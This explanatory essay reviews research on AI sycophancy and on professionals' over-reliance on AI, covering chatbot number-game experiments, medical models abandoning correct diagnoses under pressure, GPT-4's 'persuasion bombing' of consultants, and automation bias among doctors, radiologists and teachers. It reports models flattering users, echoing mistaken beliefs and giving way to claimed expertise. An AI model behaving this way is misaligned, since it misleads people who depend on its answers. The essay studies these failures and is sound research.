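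The 80 users who proposed the true rule were not harmed, because examples drawn from their hypothesis were the same as examples drawn from the truth. A professional who is usually right will therefore find an agreeable tool helpful most of the time, which may contribute to the better results that people who know their subject get from AI. However, the tool gives her no signal when she is wrong.

### The same game with real people

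To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of this game, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants chatted with GPT-5.1, and all of them first saw the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The experiment varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

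| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants given unbiased examples discovered the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to confirm people's guesses, yet it had about the same effect as the version told to do so. Flattery does not seem to have been the main problem. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to make participants feel clever, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

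Some of these differences are better supported than others. The gap in discovery between contradicting and confirming examples could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths had not preregistered the comparison that showed the fivefold gap, though the gap is large enough that chance is a poor explanation. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating. The effect on confidence is the best-supported result, and it held among people who never found the rule. Among them, those who saw confirming examples grew 10.5 points more confident in a wrong answer, and those who saw contradicting examples grew 15.8 points less confident.

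Even with random examples, about 70% of people failed to find the rule, but most of them got a strong hint from the examples that they hadn't found it. In professional work, that hint may be nearly as useful as the answer, since someone who knows she doesn't have the answer can pass the case to a specialist.

Oddly, random examples worked better than deliberate contradictions. This may be because a contradiction aimed at one guess doesn't rule out similar guesses. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps", so a participant can switch to another rule that is still too narrow.

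Every sequence the chatbot offered in the confirming condition obeyed the real rule, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would have found no error. In professional work, a hallucination check would likewise find nothing wrong with a memo that cites six genuine rulings, all on one side of a question that the courts have decided both ways.

The game differs greatly from professional work. The typical participant finished in about five minutes for $1.10 and had no prior stake in any rule. The chatbot also chose every example, whereas players in Wason's original game proposed their own and could have tried to disprove their hypothesis, although most didn't. An accountant can likewise ask a chatbot for the case against her reading of a treaty, but she may not think to.

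### From personal quarrels to professional work

The largest body of evidence on what sycophancy does to people concerns their private lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly harmful plans, such as forging a former supervisor's signature by pasting it onto a document.

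Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on users. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. People whose chatbot affirmed them felt 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger when people only imagined a dispute. Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeable responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Some called a chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. When the researchers attributed a response to an AI instead of a person, participants trusted it less but were just as influenced by it.

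All the experiments compared agreeable chatbots with critical ones. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference came from agreeable chatbots raising people's confidence and how much from critical ones lowering it. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do and did not track their later behavior.

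I expect the effect on conviction to be weaker in work like tax preparation than in personal quarrels. A tax return has a correct answer that an inspector may check, and the accountant has little pride invested in one article of the treaty over another. In a quarrel, there is no correct answer to look up, and the user badly wants to be told she was right. But many professional judgments are more like quarrels, such as whether to tell a client about an old mistake, whether a complaint has any merit, or whether a junior colleague deserved a bad review. The findings probably apply quite well to those.

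The results on trust may apply more widely. A firm that chose between two AI tools by asking its staff which they preferred could easily pick the one whose answers more often matched their own views.

### An agreeable assistant for novices

Bo and colleagues used a task closer to real work. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted mistakes, in 10 to 15 minutes per program. The students used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one was instructed to go along with whatever the student believed.

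With the agreeable chatbot, students closed 4.8% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the fully repaired one's, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. With the other chatbot, they closed 49.3%. A similar share of their questions to each chatbot was misconceived, and they relied on the answers about equally often, so the difference came from the answers themselves. One student who had the wrong idea received code that implemented it and spent several turns trying to get that code to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

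Seventeen of the 24 students noticed nothing resembling sycophancy in either chatbot, and on average the group rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some students noticed a difference but thought they had caused it themselves. One thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions.

Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. The corrective chatbot improved their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one left them roughly unchanged. The agreeable chatbot therefore did harm mostly by failing to correct errors, whereas players of the number game became surer of theirs.

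The 44-point gap is probably larger than real products would produce. Another model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the corrective chatbot had help that an ordinary assistant lacks. The researchers also told students to write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from these, because in pilot sessions, students who simply asked what was wrong with the code got much the same answer from both chatbots. This may be the study's most useful detail for professionals, since a chatbot can't agree with a user's belief until the user reveals it.

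### When a model gives up a right answer

A tool can also start with the right answer and drop it when the user disagrees, so the user loses a correction she had already received. Medical researchers have tested this most thoroughly, because exam questions have known correct answers.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, put 800 medical questions to nine models. They had picked questions that GPT-4o and two other leading models of the time reliably answered correctly. They then pressed each model for three turns and tracked the answers that had been right at first. GPT-4o abandoned 16.2% of its right answers when the simulated user merely asked it to check them, 58.1% when the user suggested that another answer was safer, 63.1% when the user offered a plausible but false argument, and 96.2% when the user posed as a chief of medicine.

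*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when users claimed expertise. When the user wrote "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.1 fell by 4.2 percentage points. When the user first claimed to be a medical expert, it fell by 19.8 points. Most of the other models also lost more accuracy when the user claimed expertise. They lost much less when the researchers put the user's profession in the model's standing instructions instead of the user's own message.

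A doctor or an accountant has good reason to mention her qualifications to get an answer pitched at her level. But if she is wrong, mentioning them may make the tool less likely to correct her.

Those models are now old, but in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including two current ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the free versions of the two most popular chat assistants use. Across 1,391 cases, a simulated patient described symptoms, received a ranked list of diagnoses, and then insisted on its own diagnosis for three turns without adding any new symptom. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong but close to the truth, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% across all nine models. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, Gemma-3-27B, one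 of the older models, adopted it half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

Current models are clearly better at rejecting the user's idea, but less good at keeping their own first answer. Counting switches to any other diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading answer in 29.5% of the close cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. Some of those changes may have done no harm, because many cases were difficult and the first answer was often wrong. But on the easier exam questions, each model lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy.

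Even when the patient expressed only mild doubt and suggested no other diagnosis, the nine models changed their leading answer in 65% of conversations on average. High stated confidence only partly prevented this. MedGemma-27B, a model tuned for medicine, had the best result of the nine, but it still gave up 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated most confident when the patient expressed doubt, compared with 1.9% when the patient asked a neutral question.

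Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. It is unclear whether thinking helps. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept far more of its right answers than DeepSeek V3.2, but Christophe and colleagues report that some reasoning models used the extra steps to justify the supposed expert's mistake. A professional who pays for a stronger model with thinking switched on may see fewer reversals than reported here, but the tests don't establish that.

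### When a model argues back

Some users have seen the opposite behaviour. Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues in which 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned GPT-4's suggestions. Its replies generally defended its first recommendation, and did so more intensely the harder the consultants pressed.

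When a consultant questioned its conclusion, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, the replies used a widening mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Some of it looks like sycophancy, and a busy reader could easily mistake it for a concession. For example, GPT-4's replies would include "You are correct in your assessment" but still recommend the same brand.

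Stephen Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. The second objection matters more because, if two brands were both defensible, sticking to one under questioning was not obviously a fault, and a human analyst might have done the same. Downes adds that a model asked to validate its answer will respond much as a person would. The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 argued but weaker evidence that its arguments led consultants into error.

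Models can apparently both stick to an answer and give way to criticism because they have two separate biases. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Researchers can get a confidence estimate from a language model without leaving it any memory of its first answer, which they can't do with a person. The models favoured an answer because they had already chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, and more than Bayes' rule would justify.

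Which bias is stronger probably depends on what the user types. The obvious way to answer a request for reasons is to defend the answer already in the conversation, while the obvious way to answer a flat objection is to revise it. The medical results fit this quite well. GPT-4o mostly kept its answers when the user asked it to verify them, but abandoned nearly all of them when a senior doctor disagreed. In the tests by Manoranjan and colleagues, most models changed their diagnosis far more often after an expression of doubt than after a neutral question. Many of the consultants were asking for clarification or justification, which would make the model more likely to keep its answer.

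This does not explain every case, because some consultants pointed out inconsistencies and still received a defence of the original answer. Models may be less likely to revise a long business analysis than a one-line diagnosis, or GPT-4 may have been less likely than its successors to revise its answers. The studies used different models on different tasks. A proper test would give one current model the same problem each time and vary only the form of the challenge.

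For now, a user can learn little from how a model responds when she challenges it. As in the number game, a model keeping its answer is evidence for that answer only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to keep a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues measured how often models keep right answers under pressure, but not how often they keep wrong ones. If the accountant had asked her chatbot whether it was sure about the treaty, it might well have written another paragraph in favour of the wrong article. If she had told it that, as a qualified accountant, she thought a different article applied, it might well have agreed with her.

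## How often do trained professionals accept a confident wrong answer?

Estimates run from a few per cent to well over half, and much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the test. The accountant with the foreign flat was working outside her field, so her case can't show what a qualified reviewer would have done with the same answer. Several experiments have given professionals wrong advice about work they are trained to do. In one, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of their mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong. In a separate experiment, law students caught most of an AI tool's mistakes.

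### Doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference material. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

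Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with altered ones.

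These averages cover all six cases, including the three on which both groups had sound advice. The planted errors clearly hurt accuracy, but if the groups did equally well on those three cases, and all six were equally hard, the second group still named the right diagnosis about 62% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong.

The trial also has no group that worked without AI. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and these figures can't show whether physicians with faulty recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. An older trial did include such a group. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and left others with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had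 median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that did better on its own, which is closer to under-reliance.

Some experiments have found larger effects than Qazi's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.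 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Here too, the comparison is with correct advice, so part of each drop comes from losing that help.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

People also defer to other people, and none of these medical experiments shows how much of the deference was specific to AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of AI by changing only the stated source of a mistake. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They randomly varied whether the grade appeared to come from a colleague or an AI grader, and whether it was three points too harsh or too lenient. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could find the fair grade by counting the correct answers,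 with four earning an 8 and one earning a 2.

The teachers then gave their own grades. The table shows how many points these were from the fair grade on average.

| Suggested grade | Label: colleague | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. The estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, and 0.20 points, or 14%, before adjustment. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

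The suggested grade mattered much more than its label. A teacher who accepted the harsh 5 would have been three points from the fair grade, which could be found by counting the ticks. Even when the suggestion carried a colleague's name, teachers ended up 1.39 points out on average, so most of the error that remained after their review had nothing to do with AI. Teachers treated both sources alike when the suggested grade was lenient, but they corrected it poorly. Under either label, they finished further from the fair grade than in the harsh condition, perhaps because few of them like to give a 2.

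Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The paper only weakly supports this. Teachers rated the grader after giving their own grade, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both conditions, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh.

Because the checklist showed the teachers the right answer, the experiment measures how reluctant they were to overrule a grade, not whether they could see that it was wrong. Real marking rarely comes with such a checklist. The teachers also judged only one exercise, with no explanation from the supposed AI, and the reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity.

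### Too little weight, and still misled

The best evidence that professionals undervalue AI comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and estimated the probability that each abnormality was present. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the ground truth.

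The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The November 2025 version of the paper reports that access to the predictions still brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Seeing the predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident or they were unsure, but reduced it when the AI was unsure or they were already confident that nothing was wrong.

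Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes, which they describe with a formula for how someone combines two pieces of evidence. Leaving aside a constant, it is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds).

The likelihood ratio measures how far the AI's prediction should shift the odds that the abnormality is present. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and her likelihood ratio would reflect only what the AI added to her own knowledge. The 2025 version of the paper estimates *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87, so radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The 2026 version estimates the model by a different method and reaches the same conclusion. Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

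An invented example shows how someone can make both mistakes at once. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI also gives 50%, based only on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. But if she treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, it counts as a ninefold rise in the odds, from the usual 1:9 to 1:1. At full weight, that would take her from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. At a weight of 0.26, the multiplier is 9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.8, and she ends up at 64%, which is still too high even though she has discounted the AI heavily.

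Players of the number game made a similar mistake with a chatbot that echoed their guesses. The radiologists' AI had no access to their opinions, so people can count the same evidence twice even when the tool isn't sycophantic. When the AI does provide new information, radiologists who give it the same low weight lose most of the benefit. Telling them to trust the AI less would increase this loss, while telling them to trust it more would make the double counting worse.

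The radiologists saw probabilities without any supporting argument, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would respond to a fluent written argument for a wrong diagnosis. The experiment otherwise resembled ordinary work. The participants read scans remotely, as radiologists often do, and were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients.

### Reviewers who caught most mistakes

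*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model tool designed for a court in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued when the other side doesn't respond. In debt cases, court staff have about four minutes per case to check that the creditor's papers meet more than a dozen requirements. The tool marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the passage in the papers that supports its answer.

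The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the tool judged each requirement 5.3 percentage points more accurately on average and 26% faster than students without it. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes.

On six of the seven groups of requirements in the study, students with the tool were more accurate than either unaided students or the tool alone. On the date of the last payment, for example, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the tool 87% and students with the tool 88%. The margin over the tool alone was at most about three points and was not statistically significant. On the seventh group, the tool alone was more accurate than students with the tool.

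Those figures also imply that the students made new mistakes. Averaged over the seven groups, the tool made about seven errors in every hundred judgments, and students using it made about six. If the students caught more than half of the tool's errors, fewer than four of those seven remained, so they must have replaced at least two or three correct recommendations with wrong answers. As with the reviewer of 200 cases, catching most of a good tool's errors leaves only a small net gain.

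The court also granted defective requests when it reviewed them without AI. It had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When they started with a wrong answer or none, and at least one AI teammate offered the right one, they failed to take it 3.9% of the time. Overall, they missed good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but these totals don't show how much the results depended on whether an AI agreed with the team's first answer.

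| Type of mistake | An AI agreed with the team | No AI agreed with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 0.5% (3 of 604) | 12.9% (8 of 62) |
| Failed to take a right answer on offer | 64.5% (20 of 31) | 2.0% (19 of 967) |

When both AIs contradicted them, teams were much more likely to drop a right answer than to reject a right suggestion. The reverse held when one AI agreed with them, as teams that were wrong usually kept their answer even though the other AI had given the correct one. Much of this looks like majority voting, which works well unless two of the voters make the same mistake. Some categories contain only a handful of cases, so the exact percentages are not reliable. When teams were confident and wrong, they failed to accept a right answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure.

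*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some contrary evidence from a trial in real clinics, where some doctors received assessments written by a chatbot. A classifier that used the doctors' notes to predict who had received these assessments did little better than chance. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result is reassuring, but if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have concluded anyway, copying it would barely change their notes. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors did when an assessment was wrong.

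### Why the results differ

The experiments that found the most over-reliance mostly used errors that researchers had planted, while those with more encouraging results used errors the AI had produced itself.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted | 3 of 6 cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted | 12 of 50 mammograms |
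| Goulas and colleagues | Planted | Every time (one grade per teacher) |
| Worledge and colleagues | Made by the AI | 2% to 13% of judgments, depending on the requirement |
| Gor and colleagues | Made by the AI | About 41% of answers |

Planting errors lets researchers see how a wrong answer affects people who would otherwise have had a right one, but it also means that the researchers decide how often the tool fails and on which cases. An AI's own errors may fall mostly on cases that reviewers also find hard, where they will usually miss the errors, or on cases that people find easy, where they will often catch them. Goulas and colleagues checked that their planted mistakes resembled ones that ChatGPT makes when it grades, but this doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

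In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of $0.20 from one failure to five, compared with the actual drop of $0.06.

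The participants were not professionals. They also had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid so little overall. But they could see which attempts had failed. A physician who misses an error learns nothing from it, so even a very unreliable tool may not make her much warier. Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but found no significant difference.

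The number of errors that reviewers accept also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of the errors from a tool that is wrong half the time, and 80% of the errors from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time. In every 100 cases, they would accept 20 errors from the first tool and 1.6 from the second, even though they are twice as likely to accept any given error from the second. The tools that made real errors in these experiments are all old now. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so reviewers will see fewer of them, but they won't necessarily catch the ones they see.

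The law students probably did well largely because the answers were easy to check. Each recommendation came with a passage from the case papers, so they could confirm a payment date by looking at the passage. Accuracy improved most where the answer was buried in many pages of evidence. The accountant could have looked up her treaty article too, but only someone who knew tax law would have seen that it was the wrong one. Easy checking isn't always enough, though, since the Greek teachers could have checked the answer they were given by counting to five.

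Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some of the radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. This fits their explanation, because a bonus doesn't help anyone judge how much two readings of the same X-ray overlap. The trivia players competed for small prizes and did very well with their AIs, but they also had human teammates to argue with and several rounds to learn which AI to believe.

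None of these experiments varied the time limit, so the effect of time pressure is unknown. The law students had ten minutes for work that the court does in four. With less time, they might have checked fewer citations, but unaided reviewers would also have missed more, so the tool might have looked even more useful. The physicians in Qazi's trial had an average of 12 and a half minutes per written case and no patients waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from such written cases or similarly structured tasks, rather than from live conversations with patients.

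The trivia teams had to commit to an answer before they saw the AIs' suggestions, while the teachers saw the suggested grade first. Answering first could help people notice a disagreement they would otherwise miss, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI before assessing them again with it, and Agarwal and colleagues report that their findings hold up across the experiment's different parts. An initial answer also gives people something to defend, as the confident trivia teams did when one AI shared their mistake.

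### Do expertise and AI training protect people?

Experience in the task itself seems to help. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 37 among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar divide among trainee radiologists. They assessed breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from ChatGPT, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of readings with sound estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. When the estimate was wrong, diagnostic accuracy fell a lot among those early in their training but stayed about the same among advanced trainees.

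Other kinds of expertise offer less protection. The Greek teachers were all qualified, and the extra deference to harsh AI grades was concentrated in groups one might expect to be more critical. The extra deference was 0.53 points among humanities teachers, 0.49 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly, 0.46 among those under 51 and 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate. It was small and could have been zero among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less at ease with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these contrasts because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The results give no reason to rely on technological confidence as a safeguard, though they don't establish that it makes people more gullible.

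In the radiology experiment, about 60% of the participants had already worked with AI tools. A later analysis of the same data, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from AI. Skill at trivia didn't predict skill at using AI either. One strong team rejected too much good advice, one weak team followed too much bad advice, and the teams that best balanced these two kinds of mistake were middling players. People seem to need both knowledge of the subject and a sense of when to doubt themselves, and having one doesn't guarantee the other.

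Qazi's trial is weaker evidence about AI training than it might seem. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points or the same amount. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only AI-trained physicians, 72 of them, because it was testing a nudge, not the training. Training may also help people make better use of good advice, but that is a different skill from catching bad advice.

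When software is nearly always right, employers can't easily tell from everyday results which of their staff would catch an error. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced and very experienced readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, at 79.7% and 82.3%. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

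## Why is it hard to know, while working, whether an AI's answer is right?

Before she signed the return, the accountant with the foreign flat needed to know the chatbot's domain accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right on real cases in one field. If she had known that it got a third of cross-border questions wrong, she would probably have called a specialist. She did not have that figure and could not have found it by rereading the reply.

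### Test scores come from other people's questions

Researchers usually measure an AI's accuracy by its average score on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Suppose a tool gets 95% of routine tax questions right and 70% of hard ones. On a benchmark with nine routine questions for every hard one, it scores 92.5%. An accountant who handles the routine questions herself and asks the tool only the hard ones will get right answers 70% of the time.

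An AI's average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of information. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the laws and precedents that AI models mentioned in their exam answers. About a third of the mentions by OpenAI's o3, an older model, were hallucinations. The rate was 66.9% for precedents but only 14.8% for laws, so the overall figure would mislead a lawyer looking for either.

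Accuracy also differs between medical specialties. Boie, Reis and colleagues found in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026) that GPT-5 answered an average of 91.1% of questions correctly across 20 specialties. In *Performance of the ChatGPT-5 Language Model in Solving a Specialty Examination*, ChatGPT-5 scored about 70% on a specialist exam in physical medicine and balneology, the medical use of baths. The second exam may have been harder, but the 91% average would still have been little help to a specialist in that field.

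Benchmarks also tend to supply the information an answer requires. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, once with only the documents that held the answer and once with the whole folder. All six did worse with the whole folder, by between 4.1 percentage points (GPT-5.6-sol) and 17.8 (Gemini-3.1-Pro). With the whole folder, they correctly answered nearly all the questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that required five. The exact scores are uncertain because only seven questions required five look-ups and the automatic grader rejected some right answers because of their wording.

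People at work also leave out facts that a benchmark question would include. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes this argument about people who represent themselves in court and describe their problems in lay terms. It argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that the model accepts the user's mistaken legal premise and builds on it. The accountant's question about which article exempted the rent contained such a premise.

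Lawyers can buy legal AI tools that search a database of real cases and statutes before writing an answer. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites those rates, but they describe old products. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, the tools were LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues last updated their paper in May 2024, before either company released its next assistant.

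A newer test had better results but covered different products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about US law to three legal tools and ChatGPT, and counted an answer as accurate only if it contained no incorrect elements. The four products scored between 79% and 81%, while a comparison group of lawyers averaged 71%, according to a summary on Xira. None of the market leaders took part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the two tests cannot show whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools have improved. A tool can therefore be wrong a fifth of the time and still be more accurate than its user, who has no way to tell which answers are wrong.

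### The right answer comes late or never

The accountant will learn of her mistake if a tax inspector opens the file, perhaps years later. Otherwise, she will count the case as one the chatbot got right.

Public records of AI errors have the same gap. By the start of June 2026, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin held 1,058 American cases in which a court reported improper use of AI in a filing. A writer for UNC Law Library finds it "somewhat chilling" that these are only the cases somebody caught and a court then reported. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text or how many errors went unnoticed, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

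A firm can pay to have the correct answers established instead, but this is expensive and imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues needed five specialists to do this for their X-rays. Even an answer key for invented cases can be wrong. Sánchez wrote the documents for his own test and still had to exclude two of the 41 questions from his later analysis because they conflicted with those documents.

Users' reports of how often they corrected an AI tool are easy to collect, but they understate its error rate because a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer no longer judges independently. The Greek teachers, for example, moved their own grades towards a suggested grade. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and its users accept 60% of those errors, their log of corrections will show an error rate of 4%, and the tool will appear more accurate the more they over-rely on it.

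The remedy is to have someone answer a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. A weaker safeguard is to show the reviewer only the output. When Sánchez audited his automatic grader, he judged 84 answers without knowing which model had produced them or whether the grader had passed them. This kept the grader's verdicts from influencing him, but a persuasive wrong answer could still have misled him.

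By the time professionals find out whether an AI tool's answers were right, the tool may have changed. LLRX reports that Magesh and colleagues noticed the legal tools' answers changing during their study. An accounting firm that waits two years for tax inspectors to test its work will learn about a model it has probably replaced. A tool's domain accuracy can also fall without any change to the software, if staff come to trust it on routine questions and start giving it harder ones.

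### What a model's confidence is worth

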